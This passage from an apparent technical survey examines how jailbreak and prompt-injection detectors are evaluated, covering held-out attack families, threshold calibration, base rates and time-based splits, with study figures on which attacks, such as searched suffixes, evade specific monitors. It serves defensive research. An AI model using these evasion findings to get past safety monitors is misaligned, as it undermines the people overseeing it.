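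However, the part of AdvGuard tested here never reads those queries. AdvGuard links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. A classifier then receives only the pattern of links and the strength of each. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same demand creates a large cluster of links. All four attacks involve this kind of repetition, so when one is withheld, the other three still leave the pattern in the training data.

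Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. On three sets of conversations, a detector that judged each prompt separately caught 69% of attacks. Adding a statistical test for unusually large clusters raised that to 100%, and this test is not trained on examples of attacks. If an untrained rule can find every attack, it matters little which families were in the training data. A harder evaluation would withhold an attack that succeeds in a single query or spreads its queries over many accounts. The study excludes cooperation between accounts from its threat model and uses a separate component for single prompts.

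The withheld-family tests were also easy because each used about 2,000 ready-made clusters, half of them benign. When Nayan and colleagues ran the full system on the same four attacks mixed with nine times as many ordinary queries, it caught between 91.1% and 100%, depending on the attack and the source of the ordinary queries.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports similarly strong transfer for a different kind of defense, which adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. Trained on three families, the defense rejected an average of 96.6% of attacks. It rejected 96.4% when trained only on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak wording, 98.3% when trained only on human-written jailbreaks, and 97.2% when trained only on suffixes found by automated search. Each average may include the family used in training, so these figures are not a strict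 test on new families. Still, the defense worked without training on jailbreak wording, perhaps because it responds to the harmful request, which all three families contain.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found much weaker transfer in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five language models. They then trained probes on each model's activations to predict whether an attempt would succeed, a different task from telling attacks apart from benign prompts. On a random split with every attack method in both the training and test sets, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

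The team next withheld each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the withheld methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. The methods shared the same 300 requests, so unfamiliar requests probably didn't cause the drop. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, but they allow that their probes might have missed a common feature.

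The probes' low accuracy on withheld methods could come from a badly placed threshold rather than a failure to transfer. On Llama-3.2-3B, even the most successful method worked only 14% of the time. If each test set held all 300 attempts with a method, as the reported sizes suggest, always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time, while the probes averaged 55% to 64%. Half the attempts in their training data had succeeded, so the probes probably predicted success too often on the withheld methods. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but an AUC for each withheld method would show whether the probes could still rank successful attempts above failed ones.

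### Seven families of attacks on agents

For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King and colleagues recorded 4,047 sessions in which an AI agent used tools inside an isolated container. In some sessions, the attacker had tampered with a tool or planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent read. After each session, the detectors examined application records and system calls. Application records contain the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network.

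The team classified attacks by the action a monitor could observe, such as running a shell command or reading stored credentials. They grouped the resulting 12 mechanisms into seven families using threat lists from OWASP, an organization that catalogues software security risks. One family contains three ways of stealing credentials, so the team always removed the three from the training data together.

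Every detector then went through two evaluations. In five ordinary folds, each mechanism appeared in both training and test in the same proportions. In seven other folds, one family was absent from training, and so were the benign sessions from the hosts (the tools and servers) on which that family's attacks had run. The study averages AUC over folds, which avoids the problem of pooling scores from different classifiers. These are some of the results:

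| Detector | Evidence | AUC, ordinary folds | AUC, withheld families |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both kinds | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| XGBoost | Application records | 0.922 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | Both kinds | 0.847 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Both kinds | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Both kinds | 0.984 | 0.791 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | System calls | 0.977 | 0.922 |

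XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored about 14 points lower when the attack families were new. Qwen3-235B scored only 2 points lower, because it had not been trained on these sessions and had only 14 labeled examples in its prompt, so its score depended less on having seen the same families before. XGBoost's lead over Qwen3-235B shrank from 14 points on the ordinary folds to 2 on the new families.

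A developer who tuned on a random validation set would also have picked the wrong version of the Llama detector. On the ordinary folds, the version that used both kinds of evidence did slightly better than the one that used only system calls, but on withheld families it did 13 points worse.

This study groups attacks into families by the attacker's action, regardless of the route the attack takes. Tampered tool servers deliver attacks in all seven families, while poisoned files, poisoned memory and malicious user prompts each deliver attacks in three. The withheld-family score therefore measures how well the defense detects a new harmful action arriving by a familiar route. An attack by a new route might be easier or harder to detect.

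Matching benign sessions by host may also make the test harder than it should be. Some hosts carried attacks from several families. Removing such a host's benign sessions from the training data leaves its attacks from the other families in place, so a detector could learn to associate the host with attacks.

Neither split varied the agent software, which was the same in all 4,047 sessions. King and colleagues therefore recorded another 592 sessions with a different model and a different agent program, using attack families the detectors had been trained on. XGBoost scored 0.842. A detector called TabPFN, which had scored 0.874 on withheld families, fell to 0.662. The team traced the fall to one feature, a count of temporary file paths. The original agent software always created such files, but the count was zero in 57% of the new sessions. A split by attack family could not have revealed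 this weakness, because the agent software never differed between training and test.

### The speech-spoofing challenges

Researchers who study fake speech have tested detectors on unfamiliar attacks since 2015. Some services identify people by voice, and attackers can try to fool them with text-to-speech, which generates a voice from text, or with voice conversion, which makes one speaker sound like another. In the ASVspoof challenges, organizers give teams labeled recordings for training and development, then score their detectors on a test set that includes spoofing methods missing from those recordings.

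| Edition | Spoofing methods in training | Spoofing methods in test | Test recordings, genuine / spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | 10, including 5 new | 9,404 / 184,000 |
| 2019, logical access | 6 | 13, including 11 new | 7,355 / 63,882 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 8 | 16 | 138,688 / 542,086 |

The 2015 figures come from *t-DCF* (2018), a paper on how to score such systems. The 2015 test set was half familiar methods and half new ones, so the organizers could compare the two under the same conditions. According to *Anti-spoofing Methods for Automatic SpeakerVerification System* (2017), the organizers chose the familiar methods because they were simple to implement. A gap between familiar and new methods could therefore partly reflect how sophisticated the attacks were.

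The 2019 edition deliberately included two test attacks that were partly familiar from training. *Spooftral* (2026) reports that 11 of the 13 test methods were new, while the other two used algorithms from the training set that the organizers had trained on different speech data. A detector that catches the original version of an attack but misses the retrained one has probably learned the quirks of one particular system.

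In ASVspoof 2019, the development data used the same six methods as the training data, so teams tuned their detectors on attacks they already knew. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports that the training set of ASVspoof 5, the latest edition, has eight text-to-speech methods, while its development set has five text-to-speech and three voice-conversion systems. Since the training set contains no voice conversion, teams now tune on at least three systems absent from the training data before their detectors are tested on 16.

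The new edition also includes attacks intended to fool detectors. Outside contributors supplied the attacks and tried them against surrogate detectors, which stood in for those the competitors would build (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). A later paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the 53 participating teams did well, but that performance fell under adversarial attacks. The contributors could not see the competitors' detectors, so even these attacks are weaker evidence than a search for attacks against the finished system.

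### How much a few families can prove

Related attacks provide less information than independent ones, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much less. It is the correlation between the outcomes, caught or missed, of two attacks from the same family. If ρ is 0, attacks from the same family are no more likely to share an outcome than attacks from different families. If ρ is 1, the detector catches or misses each family as a whole, as in the earlier example of 50 templates.

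Suppose a test has n attacks in equal families of m, and each outcome has variance σ². Each attack shares a family with m − 1 others, and each of those pairings adds a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the average outcome is then

[ nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ² ] / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent attacks it would be σ²/n. The test is therefore as precise as one with this many independent attacks, called the effective sample size:

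n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 2,000 attacks in 20 families of 100 and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and the effective sample size is about 65. If the detector misses 20% of attacks overall, the usual 95% margin of error is 9.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 if the attacks were independent. A ρ of 0.3 is not extreme, because at that overall miss rate it means the standard deviation of miss rates across families is about 22 points.

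Adding more attacks from the same families would barely help. With 1,000 attacks per family instead of 100, the effective sample size would rise from 65 to 66.5. It can never exceed the number of families divided by ρ, which is 66.7 here. Spreading the original 2,000 attacks over 40 families would raise the effective sample size to 127. The ASVspoof 5 test has 542,086 spoofed recordings from 16 methods, but at the same ρ its effective sample size would be at most about 53.

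A clean sweep can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a team draws 12 families at random from all those attackers might use, and its detector catches every one, by whatever standard the team has set for catching a family. Let q be the share of all families that the detector would miss. The chance of 12 successes in a row is (1 − q)^12. The largest q that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

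(1 − q)^12 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

At 95% confidence, then, the detector could still miss up to about 22% of families, regardless of how many attacks each family contains. If the 12 families were really eight kinds, as in *Beyond AUROC*, the limit would be 31%. For the four attacks in the AdvGuard study, it would be 53%. A team would need 29 families without a miss to bring the limit below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

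These limits are optimistic because they assume the families were drawn at random. Researchers tend to pick families that are well known, easy to reproduce or within their threat model. The calculation also assumes that one finished detector is tested on 12 new families. Leave-one-family-out testing instead trains 12 detectors on overlapping data, so their results are not independent. The company then releases a different detector, trained on all 12 families.

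When a detector catches some families and misses others, resampling by family gives a range for its average performance. The company in the earlier example had five families of 2,000 jailbreaks, and its detector missed 35% of role-play prompts when that family was withheld. Suppose the company repeats the test for each of the other four families, and the detector misses 60% of encoded prompts, 20% of translated prompts, 10% of persuasion prompts and 5% of prompts with a searched suffix. The average miss rate across the five families is 26%.

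To resample, a program draws five families at random from these five, with replacement, so one draw might contain role-play twice and no translated prompts. It includes all the attacks in each family drawn, computes the average miss rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages runs from 10% to 45%. If the program had drawn individual attacks instead, the range would have been about 25% to 27%, because every draw would have contained nearly the same mix of families. With only five families, even the wider range is probably too narrow.

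A standard error computed by resampling covers only the uncertainty from the units resampled. King and colleagues grouped malicious sessions by attack setup and benign sessions by host, then resampled those groups 1,000 times within each fold. For XGBoost with both kinds of evidence, the average standard error within a fold was 0.004 on ordinary folds and 0.059 on withheld families. The larger figure reflects how much results depend on the setups and hosts within a family. It doesn't account for the choice of those seven families, so it understates the uncertainty about results on an eighth family.

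## Setting thresholds on ordinary traffic

A detector with a lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Developers usually choose the threshold using benign inputs, so the benign data in a split also affects how many attacks the detector catches. That data needs two separate parts, one for choosing the threshold and one for checking how many false alarms that threshold causes.

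### From benign scores to a threshold

The benign inputs that developers use to choose the threshold form the calibration set. Suppose the company from the earlier example accepts false alarms on 1% of benign prompts. It scores 1,000 benign prompts and sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten prompts, or 1%, score above it. For a calibration set C, a false-alarm budget α and scores s(x), the threshold is a quantile:

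τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for x in C

The company then scores a separate benign set B and computes the realized false positive rate:

realized FPR = (inputs in B with s(x) > τ) / (all inputs in B)

The realized rate should be close to the budget if the inputs in B and C are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. A new benign score is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, which tests whether attacks come from a known source, turns such a rank into a p-value using n calibration scores:

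p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

If developers compute p(x) from benign scores and flag x when p(x) is at most α, they will flag at most a fraction α of benign inputs on average across possible calibration sets. A single calibration set, especially a small one, can produce a higher false-positive rate by chance. With 200 calibration prompts and α = 5%, *Beyond AUROC* treats observed rates up to about 9% as possibly due to chance.

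### Few attacks and many false alarms

A 1% false positive rate sounds low, but attacks may be far rarer than that. Suppose the company's chatbot receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The detector catches 95 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, depends on the share of inputs that are attacks, π:

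precision = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR )

Precision here is 95 / 10,094, or 0.94%. Catching all 100 attacks would raise it only to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% while still detecting 95% of attacks would raise it to 49%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a hypothetical small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit intrusion detectors more than missed attacks do.

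Test sets for AI defenses seldom have realistic proportions of attacks and normal traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. One of the paper's own detectors, with an AUC of 0.879, would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

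The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a rate of 12 alarms an hour to estimate workloads. At that rate, analysts would take about 840 hours to review all 10,094 alarms in the example. If an alarm stops an agent's task, tasks with more inputs are more likely to be stopped by mistake. Liu found that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of benign tool outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

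A false alarm does much less harm if it only triggers a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. A probe that needs little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the two together refuse only 0.05% of all traffic.

### Thresholds from curated prompts

In *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested whether a threshold set on curated prompts keeps its false positive rate on prompts from real users. They used four detectors that read a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations, and the fourth is a linear probe. The baseline was perplexity, which is high for text to which a language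 model assigns low probability. They ran all five on four chat models and twelve jailbreak families.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MTK and reported that it caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 at a 5% false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues came close to this result when they set the threshold using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. With that threshold, MTK caught 92.9% of attacks from one suffix-search method on Llama-2, and its false positive rate on other Dolly prompts stayed near 5%.

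With thresholds set on Dolly, MTK's false positive rate on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, was 11.6% for Llama-3, 23.6% for Llama-2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral. The probe, GradSafe and the perplexity baseline also exceeded the 5% limit on all four models, and HiddenDetect exceeded it on three. On WildChat, which also contains real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the limit.

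The small calibration set wasn't the main cause. When the team calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference either. For MTK and the probe, part of the explanation is that Dolly also supplied 300 of their 800 benign reference prompts. The calibration prompts were different ones, but they came from the same source, so they got unusually low scores and pulled the threshold down. Related data on both sides of a split can thus make false alarms look rarer, just as they can make detection look better. (Zhang and colleagues used ToxicChat in their main evaluation too, but their released code omits the thresholding step, so the comparison isn't an exact replication.)

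Real traffic can also produce fewer false alarms than expected. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic.

The false positive rate also depends on the type of benign input. Liu found that Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of benign web pages and 1.2% of benign business emails, but 30.1% of benign tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. A company that calibrated this detector on web pages and then used it to screen an agent's tool outputs would not have known to expect the higher rate.

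The share of difficult benign sessions affects a detector's false positive rate and precision, even within one kind of traffic. The detector with an AUC of 0.879 in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of benign sessions in a harder group. If 2% of all sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard.

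### Averages that hide a missed family

Tehabsim and colleagues next recalibrated the detectors on ToxicChat prompts and tested them on other prompts from the same collection. MTK's false positive rate came back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier detection had depended on a threshold that was too low for real users. The averages also covered large differences between families:

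| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template plus searched suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
| Zulu (translated request) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (templates evolved by search) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (request broken into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR (prompt refined by a language model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
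| Average of all 12 families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| Realized false positive rate | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

On Llama-3, MTK caught one of 500 SAA prompts, although its AUC for that family was 0.918. Both numbers can be right because AUC averages over all thresholds. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 92% of benign prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUC is then 0.92, but a threshold that 5% of benign prompts exceed will catch none of the attacks.

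The SAA scores on Llama-2 were bunched together in this way. Lowering the threshold raised detection from 11.4% to 100%, while the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or 11 more false alarms on the 500 benign test prompts. A few unusual prompts in the calibration set could therefore determine whether the detector catches nearly all of a family or almost none of it.

In other cases no reasonable threshold would help. HiddenDetect had an AUC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so it nearly always scored those attacks below benign prompts. The perplexity baseline caught every SAA prompt on three models, since suffixes found by search look like gibberish, but its detection rate across all attack families averaged only 21% to 25% on those models. At the stricter 1% budget, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% on any model, and MTK's averages ranged from 12.5% to 36.9%.

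The team repeated the SAA test with the 850 different requests described earlier. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of them with the SAA suffix and 96.9% without it, so the suffix hid requests that MTK would otherwise have flagged. The team reused old suffixes and counted attack prompts rather than harmful answers, so some of the missed prompts may have been harmless in practice.

The attackers in this study did not adapt. They submitted published jailbreaks and had no access to the detectors. Attackers who optimize against a detector may get more jailbreaks through. The averages also cover only twelve families, some of which are related.

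### Adding examples of a missed family

A natural response to a missed family is to give the detector examples of it. MTK makes this easy to study because its scores depend directly on a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the k nearest benign ones:

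r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)

Here m_j is the number of malicious reference prompts nearer than the j-th nearest benign one. If every m_j is zero, the average rank is (k + 1)/2. An outlier detector trained on benign prompts flags unusual sequences of ranks across the layers. Changing the reference bank changes these ranks, so the same prompt can get a different score.

When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference bank and kept the test prompts fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The 100% in the table above comes from the released configuration. Across 50 random seeds, which also changed the test prompts and the outlier detector, median detection was 30.3%. The released seeds gave the best average AUC of any run on three models and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but their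 results show that a single published configuration can be unrepresentative.

The team replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They refitted the outlier detector and reset the 5% threshold each time. The figures are averages over three reference banks, so the starting values differ from those in the earlier table.

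| Model | SAA: before | SAA: control | SAA: SAA examples added | Other 11 families: before | Other 11: control | Other 11: SAA examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100.0% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

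On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples raised SAA detection to 100% but lowered detection of the other families by six or seven points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families was about as poor under the control, so the SAA examples probably did not cause that loss. On Mistral, the change lowered SAA detection and nearly eliminated detection of everything else.

A developer who patched the Llama-3 detector and then reran only the SAA test would see the score rise from 0.2% to 100%. The improvement on SAA would be real, since the new examples did not overlap with the test prompts. But SAA would no longer be an unseen family, so the score wouldn't measure how well the detector handles the next new attack. The developer would also miss the losses on other families. Checking the average over all twelve families wouldn't help, because it would rise from 72% to 75%.

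After a patch, developers should reset the threshold, rerun every attack family and compare the results family by family. To estimate performance on new attacks, they also need a family that influenced neither the patch nor the decision to make it.

### When the protected model changes

Updating a model can make a threshold wrong even if the detector and the traffic stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on language models' activations, set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, and then replaced each model with an updated version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, it fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC never changed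 by more than 0.006, so a developer who monitored only AUC would have missed these changes.

Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts fixed the false positive rate in all nine comparisons in which Shire and Kim tried it. But the stored prompts have to be free of attacks. When they replaced ten of 1,000 calibration prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 prompts sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten high-scoring attacks are enough to push it above almost all other scores. Shire and Kim deliberately tested a worst case, but the result is a reason to be careful about calibrating on live traffic, which may contain unlabeled attacks.

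### What to report

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend that developers report three results:

- the detection rate for each attack family at a stated low false positive rate, preferably 1%
- the realized false positive rate on separate traffic like that of the deployed system
- the variation in results across several draws of the reference data, if the detector uses any

Developers would keep AUC as a secondary measure of how well a detector ranks inputs. They should also name the source and size of the calibration set, because setting a 5% budget on Dolly produced a very different detector from setting it on ToxicChat.

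Measuring a very low false positive rate takes a lot of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first version of Anthropic's system on 5,000 real conversations and found that the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At the later system's rate of 0.05%, the same sample would contain only two or three refusals. Cunningham and colleagues instead ran the later system on production traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without blocking them. Without labels, this measurement counts correctly flagged attacks along with false alarms, so it gives a rough upper limit on the false positive rate.

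## Splitting by time

A company that releases a detector in January will use it on attacks that arrive later. A temporal holdout imitates this with stored data by training the detector on everything before a cut-off date and testing it on everything after.

### How a random split trains on the future

Suppose the company's 10,000 jailbreaks arrived at an even rate over ten months, and the detector trains on a random 80% of them. When it is tested on a prompt from month three, it has already trained on about 5,600 prompts from months four to ten. If a new script appeared in month six in 50 versions, about 40 would be in the training set and the rest in the test set, even though the company had none of them when the month began. The random split therefore can't measure how well the detector catches a script that is still new.

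In *TESSERACT*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2019, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how splitting by time changes the scores of Android malware detectors. They used 129,728 apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious. In ten-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the apps, DREBIN, the detector that had learned to tell app stores apart, had an F1 score of 0.91. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, it scored 0.58. MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The team attributes the inflated scores to shuffling, which puts members of almost every malware family in the training set, even families that a detector in real use would not have encountered yet.

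Their software enforces three constraints on a split:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test period, malicious and benign examples must come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training data.
- The share of attacks in the test must be close to their share in real use, which the team put at about 10% for Android apps.

The second constraint matters because a detector can learn to recognize dates. If all the malware is older than the harmless apps, only the harmless apps will use recently added Android functions. A chatbot developer would make the same mistake by combining jailbreaks from 2023 with benign prompts from 2026, which mention newer products. Breaking the constraint can move a score in either direction. In the first study, mismatched dates raised DREBIN's F1 to 0.77, from 0.58 on a proper split. In the extended version of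 *TESSERACT* by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), which used more apps, they lowered it to 0.30, from 0.47 on a proper split.

The third constraint concerns the base-rate problem again, since F1 depends partly on precision. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a dataset that was 86% malware.

Choices made before training can also leak information from the future. Pendlebury and colleagues took their validation set from the last four months of the training year, so they tuned their detectors in date order too. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used only the 2013 training data to choose which app features its detectors could use. Choosing them from all years of data would have revealed which features later became common.

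### The area under time

One score for a long test period hides any decline within it. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore divide the period into N slots, usually months, and compute a metric f, such as F1, in each slot x_k. They then take the area under the resulting curve, which they call the area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [ f(x_k) + f(x_(k+1)) ] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

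Suppose a detector's F1 scores in four successive months are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages of neighboring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is the mean of these averages, 0.70. A detector that scored 0.7 every month would have the same AUT. A company that retrains every two months should prefer the first detector, and a company that can't retrain should probably prefer the second, so the monthly scores are worth reporting along with the AUT.

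Kan and colleagues extended the data to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, again training on the first year. DREBIN's F1 was 0.85 in ten-fold cross-validation, but its AUT over the 48 test months was 0.50. For DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, the scores were 0.84 and 0.49. The decline was uneven. DREBIN's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months, already 0.10 below its cross-validation F1. It was 0.31 in months 25 to 27, 0.55 in months 43 to 45 and 0.14 in the last three.

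The length of the test period also affected which detector looked better. Over two years, DeepDrebin scored 0.64 and the other detector 0.61, which agreed with the first study's finding that the neural network was more robust. Over four years, the two were about equal, and Kan and colleagues concluded that the earlier finding did not hold consistently.

Retraining recovers much of the loss but requires labeling new data. In the first study, retraining DREBIN every month on all new apps with correct labels raised its AUT over two years from 0.58 to 0.82, but required 71,988 labels. Labeling only the 1% of apps about which the detector was least certain took 709 labels and raised AUT to 0.71, more than half of the improvement. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, the 709 labels would take about nine days and the full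 set about 900 days, longer than the two-year test.

Newer data show the same pattern. Kamol and colleagues assembled 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. LightGBM, a detector made of many decision trees, averaged an F1 of 91.6% when training and test apps came from the same period. It averaged 40.3% across a short time gap and 35.7% across a long one, with wide variation around both. Its AUC fell much less, from 98.4% to 82.3% across the short gap and 84.0% across the long one. The detector could still rank apps fairly well, so part of the drop in F1 may come from a threshold that no longer fit the scores, or from changes in the share of malware.

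### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a similar test for language models in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Their benchmark has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries, dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

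The team then tried self-training, which needs no new human labels. Each week, the current detector labeled that week's prompts, and the team retrained it on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate for the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as retraining with true labels. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the previous week's detector to label each week's new prompts correctly.

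Self-training failed when the detector started from too little data or went too long between retrainings. With only one week of human labels and retraining every two months, it caught 95.5% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false positive rate, the same as a detector that was never retrained. A detector retrained with true labels on the same schedule caught 99.6%. Self-training also failed when attacks changed suddenly. The self-trained detector caught 12% of prompts from GCG and 9% from AutoDAN, two automated attack methods absent from the benchmark.

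For such cases, Piet and colleagues propose a second check, called active monitoring. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, a program replaces the harmful request inside it with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. The check caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. On the benchmark's own jailbreaks, it did worse than the self-trained detector, catching 81.5% at a 1% false positive rate.

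The team simulated about 3,000 of this benchmark's 3,900 jailbreaks, so most of its dates are estimates of when people might have used a script rather than records of use. The team started with 76 usable scripts from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak scripts and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, choosing half the time in proportion to a script's votes and half the time in proportion to how fast its votes were rising. They then added a different harmful request to each one.

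Each script appears about 39 times on average, and scripts from the first month can recur throughout the year, so the 5.5% miss rate covers both old and new scripts. If half of the later jailbreaks used scripts from the first month, and the detector caught all of those, its miss rate on new scripts would be 11%. The benchmark also leaves out multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks written for a single request. The team assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it.

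### Updating a defense after an attack

Piet and colleagues adapt a detector to gradual change. An earlier paper, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), starts from a successful attack. Since no defense stops every jailbreak, it proposes watching for new ones and quickly blocking the whole class each belongs to. In the paper's test, the defender sees one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then writes about 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, and the defender fine-tunes an input classifier on them.

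This cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of those strategies. For example, one strategy hid requests in a Caesar cipher or in numeric character codes, and its altered version used Morse code. Adding the generated prompts lowered the average success rate across both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3%.

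The altered versions came from the benchmark's designers, not from attackers who had tried to get past the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the updates work might exploit them. They also doubt that rapid response is enough when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

Later work has tried this on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. The guardrail is a detector that screens a model's inputs and outputs. When Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat, AI agents generate training data, check it and retrain the guardrail. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

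The study reports every version's F1 score, in percent, on six threats that emerged between April and June 2026. Readers can therefore compare the version in use when a threat appeared with the next version, which had trained on that threat.

| New threat, in order of appearance | Original version | Version in use at the time | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
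| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
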